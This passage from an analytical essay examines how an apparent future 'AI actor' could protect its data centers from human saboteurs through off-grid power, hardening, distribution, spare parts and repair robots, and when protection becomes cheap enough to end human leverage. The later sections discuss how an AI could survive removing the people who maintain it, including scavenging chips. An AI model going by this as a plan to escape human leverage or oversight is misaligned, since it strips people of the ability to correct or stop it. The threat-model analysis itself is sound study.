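Newkirk and colleagues estimated the value of getting electricity sooner. For a site with 100,000 GPUs in West Texas, off-grid solar power would cost $270 to $330 per megawatt-hour, more than three times the average grid price. But if each GPU could earn $2.40 an hour, a year of waiting for electricity would cost the owner $2.1 billion. If the site draws 100 megawatts on average, the cheaper solar design adds roughly $160 million a year to its electricity bill. Opening one year sooner would pay for about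 13 years of that added cost, ignoring interest.

Newkirk and colleagues found that off-grid solar was the cheapest option in 85% of American locations when the value of speed was included. The share fell to about 55% if developers could get a gas plant running in three years instead of four. These results assume that the chips would sit idle until power was available. An owner who could use them at another site would lose less by waiting.

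The cost of off-grid solar power depends on the worst weather rather than the average. Two sites in the model get about the same sunlight over a year, but power costs $210 per megawatt-hour at the one in Colorado and $610 at the one in foggy northern California, because the California site's batteries have to last through longer periods of low sunlight.

Newkirk and colleagues designed these sites to meet their full demand in 99% of hours, allowing up to 88 hours of shortfall a year. Raising that to 99.9% was not worth the cost anywhere for an owner who cared only about the value of the lost computing. An owner who accepts 88 hours of shortfall to save money seems unlikely to give up a major plan because saboteurs might cause another ten hours.

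### What the 2025 proposal had not shown

In *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI*, Reinhardt (2025) argued for sites that get about 90% of their electricity from solar panels and 10% from gas, with batteries and no grid connection. He called the approach unproven. As far as he knew, no data center was running this way, and the software to operate one reliably did not yet exist.

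Reinhardt suggested that developers run a 1-megawatt site for several months, then run it again while deliberately causing problems such as failed parts or wild swings in demand. They would repeat both tests at 10 and 100 megawatts. He estimated that a full-size, 500-megawatt site would cost $25 billion to $30 billion, which would be too expensive for even the largest equipment makers to build as a test. Reinhardt works for XFR, a company that hopes to see such sites built, so his list of gaps is more convincing than his optimism about closing them.

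Large data centers have since begun to run on their own gas turbines. But Thomas found that developers who promise clean energy almost always build gas first, so nobody seems to have built the mostly solar version at a large scale yet. A gas-fired site would leave the AI actor dependent on somebody to keep supplying gas.

A solar site would be hard to disable by destroying its panels. The 500-megawatt example has roughly five million of them spread over about 20 square miles, nearly the area of Manhattan, so destroying a hundred would remove 0.002% of its solar power. However, a fault in the software that coordinates the panels could affect all of them at once, and Reinhardt considers protecting such sites from cyberattack both necessary and difficult.

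### Layers of physical protection

Independent power does not protect the chips from someone inside the building, so owners also rely on several layers of hardening. If each of three layers independently stops 80% of intruders, fewer than 1% get past all three. But an employee whose job takes them through two of the layers has a 20% chance of getting past the third.

The outermost layer of protection is open ground and barriers, which keep strangers away from the equipment and give guards time to notice intruders. A barrier that delays an intruder for ten minutes is useful if guards arrive in five, but not if the nearest help is an hour away. An AI actor that could not call the police would need its own human or robotic guards.

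Access control limits who may enter each part of the site. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) describes biometric checkpoints and robot guard dogs at some American data centers. Owners largely decide how much of this to buy. Demand seems to be growing. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites a survey in which 61% of professionals named physical security as a leading threat to data centers, up from 40% in 2024. The survey measured concern, which drives security spending, rather than attacks.

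Stronger structures can withstand fires, crashes and small explosions. A former federal prosecutor told Bloomberg Government that data centers can do very little about a bomb from a fighter jet, but individuals can't carry out that kind of attack.

Owners can also divide a site into sections with their own power, cooling and fire barriers. In the earlier example of an insider who destroys one of 20 sites, the loss would fall from 7.5% of a year's output to about 1.9% if the site had four fully separate halls and the insider could destroy only one. Separation gives some of the benefits of distribution without a second location, but it doesn't help if the same person can enter all four halls.

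Saboteurs are so rare that most of the people rejected by even a good vetting test would be harmless. Suppose one applicant in 100,000 would become a saboteur, and a test catches 80% of saboteurs but wrongly rejects 5% of everyone else. Among 100,000 applicants, the owner would turn away about 5,000 harmless people for an 80% chance of stopping one saboteur. Requiring two people for any action that could do great damage may be more practical, because a lone saboteur would then need to deceive or recruit a colleague.

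### Protection against theft is not protection against destruction

Security engineers distinguish between confidentiality, integrity and availability. A model is confidential if nobody can steal it, has integrity if nobody can secretly change it, and is available if it works when its owner needs it. Destroying a data center is an attack on availability, but much of the recent work on AI security is about the other two.

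RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes sites for running finished models under threat from the most capable states. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and connects them through data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. Engineers would also prove mathematically that the most important components work as intended. RAND believes owners could build such sites with existing technology, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and trial projects. They are less suitable for general use because they have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access.

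These sites aim for level 5 on the RAND scale mentioned earlier. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* separately tries to turn that level into requirements. An individual would have very little chance of stealing a model from such a site, but data diodes and proofs that software is correct don't prevent fires or power outages.

Some choices that prevent theft also make outages harder to deal with. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026), Comer, who works at RAND, and Young present what looks like a related design, with no networking and as few people on site as possible. Fewer people means fewer potential insiders, which protects against both theft and sabotage, but may slow repairs. Without a network, the site can't hand its work to another when it fails. Comer and Young accept this and plan for "delay-tolerant, intermittent" availability. Their site would suit users who can wait, but an AI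 actor could not serve the public from it.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, takes a broader view that includes sabotage. Its paper *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by Grunewald and Brass Gershovich, recommends that Western governments create a security standard for AI data centers, fund research into neglected defenses, help companies and governments share information about incidents, and stop relying on China for key components.

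Most of the research that IAPS recommends would protect secrets, for example by making it harder to smuggle weights out of a building. Trusted suppliers would help against both theft and destruction, since someone who tampers with a component before delivery might be able to do either. A standard could also cover both, depending on what it requires. In July 2026, the American standards agency NIST published a draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, which examines threats and gaps in security and offers basic recommendations.

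Sharing information might be the most effective defense against individuals. IAPS reports that OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone, without links to a foreign government. That may have been reasonable for one incident, but if every company keeps quiet about lone attackers, none of them can see whether the same person or kind of attack is targeting several of them.

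Owners can easily back up a model's weights, but IAPS notes that a file of several terabytes is too large for a thief to memorize and difficult to take out unnoticed. An owner can therefore make a model very hard to steal or erase, while the machines that run it remain just as easy to break.

### Underground and in orbit

A site deep underground takes hardening close to its limit. Rock protects the chips better than a wall does, and guards have fewer entrances to watch. But the site still needs electricity, cooling, and people or robots to maintain it, and every replacement part has to come in through those few entrances. After a fire, clearing the damage and rebuilding would probably take longer than in an ordinary building. An owner who moves underground can therefore expect fewer successful attacks but a longer recovery after each one. If the move halved the number of successful attacks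 and doubled the length of outages, the expected loss would stay the same.

No individual could physically reach a data center in orbit, and solar panels could power it without a grid or fuel. It would still depend on communication with the ground and on the people or systems authorized to command it, so an insider could remain a threat.

The main problem with putting chips in orbit is ordinary wear, because no technician can visit to replace them. If 5% of the chips failed permanently each year, 77% would still work after five years, and the owner would have lost about 12% of the planned computing over that period. This is nearly six times the share of output lost to saboteurs in the worst row of the earlier table, so at that failure rate, moving to orbit to escape sabotage would lose more computing than it saved.

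An AI actor might still put compute in orbit for cheap solar power, or to preserve a small reserve that nobody on Earth could destroy. It could also treat each satellite as disposable and replace it every few years, but its compute would then depend on rockets and launch sites on the ground.

### Defending many sites at once

When an owner strengthens one site, an attacker may choose another. In 2007, Robert Powell published a mathematical analysis of this problem as it applies to terrorism, as did Vicki Bier and two colleagues. In a simple version, the defender divides a fixed budget among its sites. The attacker sees the defenses and attacks wherever the expected damage is greatest.

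Let *v*<sub>i</sub> be the loss if an attack on site *i* succeeds, and *p*<sub>i</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>) the chance of success when the defender spends *x*<sub>i</sub> there. The attacker chooses the site with the highest expected loss, *p*<sub>i</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>) × *v*<sub>i</sub>, and the defender tries to make that maximum as low as possible. As long as one site has a higher expected loss than the others, the defender gains by moving money to it. The best allocation therefore gives every defended site the same expected loss. A site gets no money if its *v*<sub>i</sub> is lower than that shared expected loss.

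For example, suppose losing site A would do 10 units of damage and losing site B would do 4. An attack on either site succeeds with probability 1/(1 + *x*), where *x* is the amount spent protecting that site, and the defender has 5 to spend. If the defender spends everything on A, the expected damage from an attack there falls to 1.7, but the attacker can hit B instead and do 4 units of damage. If the defender spends 4 on A and 1 on B, the expected damage is 2 at either site. Moving 1 from A to B leaves A slightly less protected but halves the expected damage from the attacker's best option.

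Bier and her colleagues also found that a defender who doesn't know what the attacker values does better by making its defenses public, because attackers who can see them may choose a target that matters less to the defender. An AI actor might therefore publicize the guards at its most important sites and not hide that its other sites have few.

The theory fits a calculating saboteur better than some of the people described earlier. Someone angry about a data center in their own town may not drive to a less protected one in another state. If most attackers are like this, extra guards at one site prevent attacks there without causing many elsewhere. The owner should then spend more wherever local opposition is strongest.

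The same model shows when hardening and distribution compete for money. An owner can put all its compute in one large site or divide it equally among ten small ones, with the same total protection budget either way. The table gives the expected share of compute lost per attempted attack for two kinds of protection. With gradual protection, if the owner spends *x* on a site, an attack there has a 1/(1 + *x*) chance of success. With all-or-nothing protection, the chance is 100% if the owner spends less than 5 on the site and 5% if it spends 5.

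| Security budget | Gradual: one large site | Gradual: ten small sites | All-or-nothing: one large site | All-or-nothing: ten small sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 5.0% | 5% | 10% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 1.7% | 5% | 0.5% |

With gradual protection, ten small sites always lose less than one large site, but their advantage shrinks as the budget grows. With all-or-nothing protection and a budget of 10, the owner can fully protect the large site but only two of the ten small ones. The attacker picks one of the other eight, and the ten sites lose twice as much as the large one. All-or-nothing protection is common, since a site needs a guard day and night whether it holds a thousand chips or a million.

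The table assumes that using ten locations costs nothing extra. If dividing the compute does cost extra, that money has to come out of the security budget. With gradual protection and a budget of 10, ten small sites lose less than one large site only if dividing the compute costs less than 9. If an owner is already spreading out to find enough electricity, the security budget doesn't have to cover the division, and all of it can go to guards.

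Average losses also don't show how often losses occur or how large each one is. With gradual protection and a budget of 10, the owner of the large site loses everything in about one attempt out of 11, while the owner of the ten small sites loses a tenth of its compute in half of attempts. An AI actor in a race might strongly prefer the frequent small losses, because it could survive them. The small sites help less if the owner can't move work between them in an emergency, and Bloomberg Government reports that companies have had few real chances to practice this.

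## Automated repair and replacement

To shorten the outage after a successful attack, the owner needs spare parts, people or machines to install them, and factories that keep making more. Guards and walls can make such attacks rarer, but they don't help restore service afterward.

### Why recovery time matters as much as resistance

Engineers define availability, the share of time that a system is working, as

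availability = time between failures / (time between failures + recovery time)

where both times are averages. Suppose a site runs for 300 days between failures and takes 30 days to recover from each one. Its availability is 300/330, or 91%. If better guards doubled the time between failures to 600 days, availability would rise to 95%. Halving the recovery time to 15 days would have exactly the same effect, because 600/630 equals 300/315.

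Owners can sometimes cut recovery time by much more than half. Cutting it from 30 days to three would raise availability to 99%, and guards would have to make failures ten times as rare to match that. Fast recovery helps whatever the cause, including fires, storms and ordinary breakdowns, so owners don't have to predict who will attack or how.

Software can move work away from a broken machine within minutes, but replacing the broken part takes a technician or a robot hours or days. If nobody has the part in stock, the owner has to wait for a factory to make it, which can take years.

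### Software that works around broken machines

Large training runs need fast recovery even without saboteurs, because a system with enough chips always has something broken. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs for 54 days and had 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Automated recovery still kept the run productive more than 90% of the time.

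To restart an ordinary run after a failure, the software has to find the faulty machine, replace it, reconnect the chips and load the latest checkpoint. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) explains why this gets harder as runs grow. More chips mean more failures, and each restart takes longer. Reconnecting the chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds with 98,000. On about 32,000 GPUs, Meta kept 95% to 97% of the time productive. With 100,000, something fails every 18 minutes and recovery takes up to ten, so the run makes progress for only eight minutes out of 18, or 44% of the time.

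One solution divides a training run into replicas of several thousand GPUs, which can drop out and rejoin like the learners in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. When a GPU fails, only its replica has to restart. In measurements on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the delay after a failure from ten minutes to three, which would raise productive time to 80%. The model's quality didn't suffer noticeably, though this was tested with only 256 GPUs.

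The design also places replicas in different buildings. If one building lost power, the replicas elsewhere should be able to continue, although Salpekar and colleagues were mainly concerned with failed GPUs and servers.

The Chinese company ByteDance achieved up to 97% productive time in a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). It kept standby machines ready and could undo recent code changes, because engineers' mistakes cause some failures.

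*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a less productive run, which lasted 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs and was productive only 77% of the time. It recovered from 103 interruptions, with a median recovery time of 9.7 minutes. If every recovery had taken that long, the total would have been about 17 hours, or 3% of the run. Unless a few recoveries were extremely long, most of the lost time must have had other causes, such as repeating lost work.

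The hardest faults to diagnose produce wrong numbers without an obvious breakdown. In Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs, engineers traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, but finding the causes took several hours to several days. In three months, ByteDance's system identified 38,236 failures that gave an explicit error signal and 5,948 that did not.

An individual who broke a few servers would therefore add more failures to the many that software already handles each day. But the software only works around the damage, so each broken machine leaves the owner with one fewer spare until somebody fixes it.

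### Robots that swap parts

Robots did very little of this repair work in 2026. Meta has machines that move heavy server racks and track inventory, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which draws on reporting by WIRED. Some sites also have a finger-like device that presses a power button when a remote operator triggers it (Bai, *Meta prova i robot nei data center*, 2026).

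More useful robots are still being tested. Since June 2025, Meta has been testing two robots with two arms each on cabling work in Altoona, Iowa. They are slower than technicians and need supervision. At a site in Ohio, the company is testing robots that remove components and push them back into place, a common fix for a bad connection.

Meta's inventory robots can have trouble with corners and cables, and their cameras can't tell a green warning light from a red one. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots can't yet do the intensive cabling that Nvidia's GB300 systems need. Helen Oleynikova, who runs a robotics company, told WIRED that there had been "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution."

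In earlier trials elsewhere in the industry, robots sometimes crushed servers while attempting simple tasks, according to Bai. Robots have since become cheaper, and the AI models that control them are much better. A worker at Meta estimated that a successful cabling robot could take over up to 80% of the work in some jobs. But Meta says it needs more skilled workers, and it has started programs to train thousands of them a year.

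Automating 80% of repairs could let a data center run for much longer without people, though it would still need them eventually. Suppose 2% of a site's working servers break each month and need physical repair. Without technicians or robots, the site would lose a fifth of its servers in 11 months. If robots could repair 80% of the broken servers, the same loss would take more than four and a half years. This assumes that the robots, power and cooling keep working.

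A strike by technicians would be much less urgent for an owner with such robots, even though the owner would still need technicians eventually.

### Parts and the factories that make them

Robots can install only parts the owner has. In the mid-2020s, buyers often waited two years or more for a large transformer, and new orders for large gas turbines could take longer. The shortage of electrical equipment described earlier therefore also limits recovery.

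Owners can shorten the wait by keeping spares, but they need more of them when delivery takes longer. Suppose an owner has 20 sites, each with one essential transformer that fails once in 40 years on average. If a replacement takes two years to arrive, the owner will have an average of one on order. Keeping one spare would then leave 63% of failures without an immediate replacement, while keeping three would leave 8%. If replacements arrived in three months, keeping one spare would leave only 12%. These figures assume that failures are independent, and a wave of attacks could use up the spares much sooner.

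Replacement chips are harder to get from new suppliers. AI Impacts, a research project on the long-term effects of AI, notes that each step in making advanced GPUs relies on only a few key companies, which are scattered around the world. GPUs last about five to seven years, so an AI actor that lost access to new ones would gradually lose its compute even if nobody attacked it. In the Asterisk debate, Cotra calls the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC the bottleneck for producing AI chips, including those that Google designs for itself.

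An AI actor could reduce this dependence by storing finished chips or having plants built in more places. But stored chips earn no revenue, and newer chips soon outperform them.

Automation is further along in some kinds of construction. At a solar site that will help power Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana, ten 72-ton robots drive nearly 1,000 steel piles into the ground each day, according to *Meta's Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots* (Ticong, 2026). This heavy, repetitive work on open ground suits robots much better than threading cables through a crowded rack.

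### How growth replaces what was lost

An owner who is already buying chips quickly may not need a special repair effort. Suppose its total stock of compute, *C*, doubles every year. After *t* years, deliveries will have added *C*(2<sup>t</sup> − 1). If an attack destroys a share *x* of the original stock but deliveries continue as planned, the owner regains its old level when

(1 − *x*)*C* + *C*(2<sup>t</sup> − 1) = *C*

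which gives *t* = log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *x*) years. Losing 1% sets the owner back about five days and losing 90% about 11 months.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that deliveries continue. If an owner instead paid for new chips with the income from its old ones, losing half its stock would also halve its purchases, and regaining the old level would take log<sub>2</sub>(1/(1 − *x*)) years.

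| Share of compute destroyed | Deliveries continue as planned | Purchases shrink with the surviving stock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 days | 5 days |
| 10% | 50 days | 56 days |
| 50% | 7 months | 12 months |
| 90% | 11 months | 40 months |

The two assumptions give almost the same answer for losses of the size an individual might cause, but very different answers for losses that only a war or a very large common-cause failure could produce.

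When the owner who lost 90% regains its old level after 11 months, it would have had nearly twice as much compute without the attack. But the lost chips matter less as the stock grows. If the owner had expected eight times its original compute after three years, the loss would delay reaching that level by less than two months.

Epoch AI estimated at the end of August 2026 that Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio had the computing power of 536,000 H100s, a common type of Nvidia GPU, and that this would grow to 1,164,000. If half the existing chips failed, Meta could replace them with about 43% of the planned additions. A fire that destroyed the buildings would be worse, because Meta would have nowhere to install the new chips.

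This protection would also disappear if growth slowed. If compute doubled only once a decade, the times in the middle column would be ten times as long, and replacing a 90% loss would take more than nine years. An AI economy that had stopped growing would need spare capacity or a reserve of parts instead.

### What a military campaign could achieve

A 2026 model of military strikes on American and Chinese compute gives a rough upper bound on the delay that individuals could cause by destroying machines, because a state might destroy 90% of a country's AI compute, which no individual could do.

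The model estimates when each country would have enough compute to train a superintelligence, meaning an AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It combines forecasts of how much compute the country will own with forecasts of how quickly better algorithms will reduce how much is needed. It then removes some of the compute and calculates how much later the country would have enough.

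A single campaign that destroyed 50% to 90% of a country's existing compute made little difference to the date, because so much new compute was about to arrive. Damage to the chip supply caused a maximum delay nearly ten times as long, but only if it came early, because most of the necessary chips were already in place by the time AI was close to superintelligence. Attacking both existing compute and the chip supply remained effective for longer. In the most extreme scenario, the attacker first destroyed 90% of existing compute and then kept destroying 90% of the new compute that arrived each month.

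The overall estimate is a delay of roughly one to five years. No scenario produced a delay of more than three years if the attack came in the last year before superintelligence. A campaign would have to hit at least several dozen sites. The defender could recover much of the lost time by giving 90% of the remaining compute to its leading AI company.

A few individuals would fall far short of this. If one of them destroyed a site with 1% of an AI actor's compute, planned deliveries would replace it in about five days. But an AI actor that already used all its compute for its own purposes would have nothing to take from other companies, so it couldn't recover from larger losses the way a country in the model does.

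The model also leaves out shared software faults, attacks on people and the possibility that investors would stop paying for new data centers. It assumes that builders continue with their plans, which is close to assuming that the attacks are strategically irrelevant, so it can't be used to prove that they are. It shows only that a determined builder could continue after enormous losses.

### The claim that AI projects are easy to sabotage

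Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that sabotaging a rival's AI project is relatively easy and that protecting one is impractical. They estimate that building data centers deep underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise total costs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Even then, rivals could interfere during construction or threaten something other than the AI project. They expect a standoff that might postpone superintelligence.

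Wildeford and Delaney reply in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a country can rebuild data centers and move training elsewhere. Nuclear retaliation would almost certainly cause devastation, but nobody knows how well sabotage of AI would work. A defender of the original paper responds in the comments that states can cripple projects that need huge amounts of compute in one place, and suggests that states might agree to keep their compute centralized so that it remains vulnerable.

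Part of the disagreement is about time. A state may find it easy to stop an AI project for a month but very hard to keep it stopped for ten years. Hendrycks and colleagues are concerned with a race in which a short lead could be decisive, so a month might be enough. After one AI actor had won and reached a settlement with humanity, a month's delay would usually be only a setback.

The argument also depends on the attackers being states, which can strike again when a rival rebuilds. An individual usually gets one attempt and may go to prison afterward. Even if states can easily sabotage AI, individuals may therefore have little influence.

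### How long AI will need human labor

Recovery from an attack still requires people at almost every level above software. Cotra forecasts that self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and thinks it might arrive within five. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, puts the chance of it arriving within 20 years at under 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10% to 20% chance that it will never happen.

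In their debate in Asterisk, Lee argued that robots' bodies are not good enough. Human hands have many touch sensors and can move very precisely, while robots still struggle to pick things up without crushing them. Cotra thought the main problem was more likely robots' "brains". If so, better AI could make existing robots useful. Factories already produce at least thousands of humanoid robots a year.

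The difference matters because it determines when to start counting the years of growth. If production starts at 10,000 useful robots a year and doubles annually, it would take ten years to make 10 million robots and between 13 and 14 years to make 100 million, ignoring those that wear out. Cotra's forecast looks possible if today's robots count as the start of this trend. If Lee is right that they don't, the trend hasn't started yet. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a robot with all the necessary abilities to the 100 million or a billion that he thinks replacing people would require.

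Lee also worries about repair costs. A prototype might work for a week before a motor in its elbow fails, while a human body can work for decades. Breakdowns matter even more if robots have to repair one another. If each robot works for 100 hours between breakdowns and then needs 20 hours of repair by other robots, a fifth of the robots' labor goes to repairs. If each needs more than 100 hours of repair, the robots can't maintain their own numbers, however many the owner starts with.

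Their other major disagreement is about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that experienced workers have but never write down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left behind all the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the plants. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge beforehand, because automating chip production would be profitable. She also thinks very capable AI could learn missing skills by reading, experimenting and making mistakes.

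Lee's experience with earlier robots makes him cautious. Six years before the debate, he wrote about sidewalk delivery robots that seemed ready to spread everywhere. The company behind them grew, but the robots remained uncommon, even though he couldn't identify a technological breakthrough they still needed. He expects most companies to buy cheaper, specialized robots and pay a person to do the remaining 1% to 5% of each job.

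Cotra's forecast doesn't depend entirely on humanoid robots, because she thinks very intelligent AI systems might direct research into tiny, self-copying machines inspired by living cells. Lee accepts that this is possible but thinks it could require decades of new research. It would be difficult to rule such machines out or to predict when they might arrive.

Cotra and Lee both consider a less demanding milestone, in which AI directs unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces. Cotra thinks thousands of people might be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee agrees that AI could manage a society this way at least a decade before robots could replace everyone, but he doubts that people would put up with it and thinks it would take far more of them. If an essential mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, somebody has to be at that mine, and the same is true of thousands of other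 places.

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. She proposes tracking this number over time. That would be more useful for judging an AI actor's security than a single date for complete independence, because the actor could come to need far fewer people decades before it needed none.

Lee's argument about hard-to-automate jobs seems stronger for the whole supply chain than for data centers. An owner can design a new data center around its robots, with wider aisles and parts that are easy to remove, but can't as easily redesign every mine and chip plant in the world. Routine repairs may therefore stop depending on human labor well before chip production does.

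### Whether an AI could remove the people who maintain it

AI Impacts argues that an AI which killed everyone today would probably destroy itself too. Power plants would break down without their operators, and the AI would have no way to replace its GPUs when they wore out. A highly intelligent AI might be able to learn all the necessary work, but it couldn't be sure without practicing. Robots with good hands would not be enough, since most people have good hands and still need years to learn a skilled trade.

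People would probably notice an AI running its own chip plants, even if they had failed to notice that it was hiding its goals. The AI could try to persuade or force skilled workers to help, but it would need many people in different countries to cooperate.

A critic of the argument said it overlooks obvious ways an AI could reduce these problems. For example, the AI might not need to keep the whole economy going. It could begin with one computer, a solar panel and a couple of remotely controlled robots, then scavenge chips and panels from abandoned buildings. If it used only a tenth of the existing GPUs at a time and each lasted six years, the stock would last 60 years, provided the stored ones didn't deteriorate. That could be long enough to learn how to make new chips.

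This reply is a convincing objection to the claim that the AI would certainly die, but the AI would still be taking a large risk, because it would give up almost all its computing power and depend on skills it had never tested. An AI with long-term goals would have a strong reason to wait until it was self-sufficient, though one that didn't care about its own survival might not wait. Cotra also thinks AI would need to be self-sufficient before it could wipe out humanity without destroying itself.

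The same dependence on human workers gives an AI actor a reason to keep them alive and willing to work, but not to make concessions to a saboteur, who usually does none of that work.

### The people who do the repairs

Until robots can replace repair workers, the AI actor depends on them, and an attacker could use them to reach its machines. Extra technicians can speed up recovery, but each one is also a potential insider threat.

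In most cases, the faster recovery that technicians provide is probably worth far more than the added risk of sabotage. Suppose a site employs 50 technicians, and each has a one-in-100,000 chance per year of destroying it. If rebuilding takes 18 months, the expected loss is about 0.075% of the site's yearly output. If the technicians raise the site's availability from 95% to 99%, the gain is more than 50 times the expected loss. The owner would replace them with robots to prevent sabotage only once the robots could achieve almost exactly the same availability.

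As robots take over more of the work, fewer people will be able to damage a site from inside, but each remaining worker may become harder to replace. Ten workers refusing to work would have little effect in a workforce of 100,000, but if only 100 remain to do the jobs that robots can't, losing ten could leave some sites without repairs. Cotra points out in the debate that once AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of defectors or coerced workers could become important.

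The effect of automated repair on people's bargaining power depends on how quickly the number of technicians falls and whether those who remain can act together. Robots that could do every repair would end the dependence on technicians and remove their physical access to the machines, so the only remaining insiders would be those who can give the robots orders.

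## When protection becomes cheap enough to end human leverage

Extra copies, sites, power plants, guards and spare parts cost the AI actor money. If people would stop attacking in return for something cheaper, the actor is better off making a deal than buying protection. Once protection is cheaper than any deal people would accept, sabotage no longer gives them leverage.

### The threshold

Let *G* be the loss that a deal with people would avert, *K* the cost of the cheapest protection that would avert the same loss, and *m* the smallest concession people would accept. As explained earlier, the actor won't concede more than the smaller of *G* and *K*. A deal is therefore possible only if

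*m* ≤ min(*G*, *K*)

As long as attacks would do enough damage to matter, people lose their leverage when the cost of protection, *K*, falls below the smallest concession they would accept, *m*. Suppose they want at least 1% of the actor's yearly output. If protection costs 3% and the attacks would cost the actor more than that, any concession between 1% and 3% leaves both sides better off. If protection costs only 0.8%, the actor buys it and offers people nothing they would accept.

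The threshold depends on how much people demand as well as on technology. People who would settle for 0.5% could still get a deal when protection costs 0.8%.

Only extra spending counts toward *K*, so leverage can end sooner than the full price of protection suggests.

### What a gigawatt of AI costs

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that an AI data center typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion going to computing hardware and $14 billion to the building, cooling, electrical equipment, labor and land. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports other estimates per gigawatt, $35 billion from the research firm Bernstein and $50 billion to $60 billion from Nvidia. In Bernstein's breakdown, GPUs make up 39% of the cost, networking about 13%, and mechanical and electrical systems close to a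 third.

In a separate model that spreads these costs over the life of the equipment, Epoch AI finds that a one-gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year. The figure is $13 billion if the computing hardware lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. The model's assumptions imply that electricity makes up roughly $590 million, or 7%, of the annual total, so an outage is wasteful mainly because it leaves expensive chips idle. If a site of this size earns $11 billion a year, the middle of Thomas's range, it loses about $30 million in revenue for each day of complete outage.

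*Securing Data Centers* (Dunton, 2025) reports that many data centers spend 5% or less of their building budget on physical security, and that the largest companies sometimes spend less than 1%. These budgets seem to leave out the chips. Epoch AI's figures put the cost without chips at $14 billion per gigawatt, so 5% would be $700 million and 1% would be $140 million. By comparison, generators, turbines and backup batteries make up about 10% of Bernstein's total, or $3.5 billion, although some of the turbines may be a site's main source of power.

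Dunton wrote for a trade association whose members sell security equipment, so she had a reason to present this spending as too low. But even $700 million is about 23 days of revenue. Ignoring interest, the spending would pay for itself if it prevented one outage of that length during the building's life.

Owners may spend little because they consider sabotage unlikely. IAPS explains weak security against hackers differently, arguing that private companies don't bear the full cost of a breach to competitors and national security. An AI actor that controlled most of the economy would bear more of these costs, so it might spend more than today's companies. It could also spend more efficiently if it designed its own sites, because it could build security into all of them from the start, which IAPS notes costs less than adding it later.

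### One budget for five measures

The table estimates what an AI actor would pay each year to add all five kinds of protection to one gigawatt of compute. It uses $11 billion of revenue as the gigawatt's yearly output. Following Epoch AI's model, the yearly cost includes 24% of the price of computing hardware and 13% of the price of facilities, to cover wear and the cost of capital. The quantities are assumptions chosen to be roughly consistent with the earlier examples.

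| Measure | What the actor adds | Yearly cost | Share of output | Would it buy this without saboteurs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup weights | Ten copies, with staff to guard and test them | $1 million | 0.01% | Yes |
| Distribution | Smaller sites, which raise all costs except computing hardware by 10% | $182 million | 1.7% | Perhaps |
| On-site power | Gas engines instead of grid power | $184 million | 1.7% | Often |
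| Hardening | A security budget of 10% instead of 5% | $91 million | 0.8% | Probably not |
| Faster repair | Three spare transformers for every 20 in use, and 2% more computing hardware | $178 million | 1.6% | Mostly |
| Total | | $636 million | 5.8% | |

Storing a copy of a 2-terabyte model's weights takes about $20 of hardware at the storage price in Bernstein's analysis, which is about $20,000 for two petabytes. Nearly all of the $1 million is for staff.

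The cost of distribution is the least certain. An earlier version of Epoch AI's model estimated a yearly cost of $10.8 million per megawatt for a 100-megawatt site, compared with $8.5 million for the gigawatt site in the later version. If size explained the whole difference, small sites would cost an extra $2.3 billion a year per gigawatt, or 21% of output. But the earlier version also assumed older servers and prices, so the actual extra cost is probably much lower.

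The budget leaves out idle sites because keeping 5% of capacity unused would cost about $425 million a year, more than any measure in the table. An actor would do better to give its spare machines work that can wait. The budget also leaves out repair robots, since working ones don't exist yet. Spare parts can't replace a building that has burned down, so the package would reduce the average outage to a few days only if almost every successful attack did damage that technicians could repair.

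### Spending that saboteurs don't cause

Most owners would want much of this package even if nobody attacked data centers. They buy on-site power to open sooner, and spare parts because machines break. Reliability also saves them money. Insurance Times cites a calculation by the insurance company Parametrix for a 100-megawatt site with $144 million in annual rent. A 45-minute outage there could oblige the owner to give its customers $24 million in credits, a sixth of the year's rent.

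Building data centers far apart protects them against tornadoes as well as saboteurs. Swiss Re, which insures insurance companies, estimates that about 40% of American data center capacity could be in areas with significant tornado activity, often in clusters that a single storm could hit. Karen Clark, who runs a risk-modeling company, says in Hindustan Times' *The next big opportunity in data centers* that developers can't protect a site from the strongest tornadoes and rely on the low chance that one will hit it.

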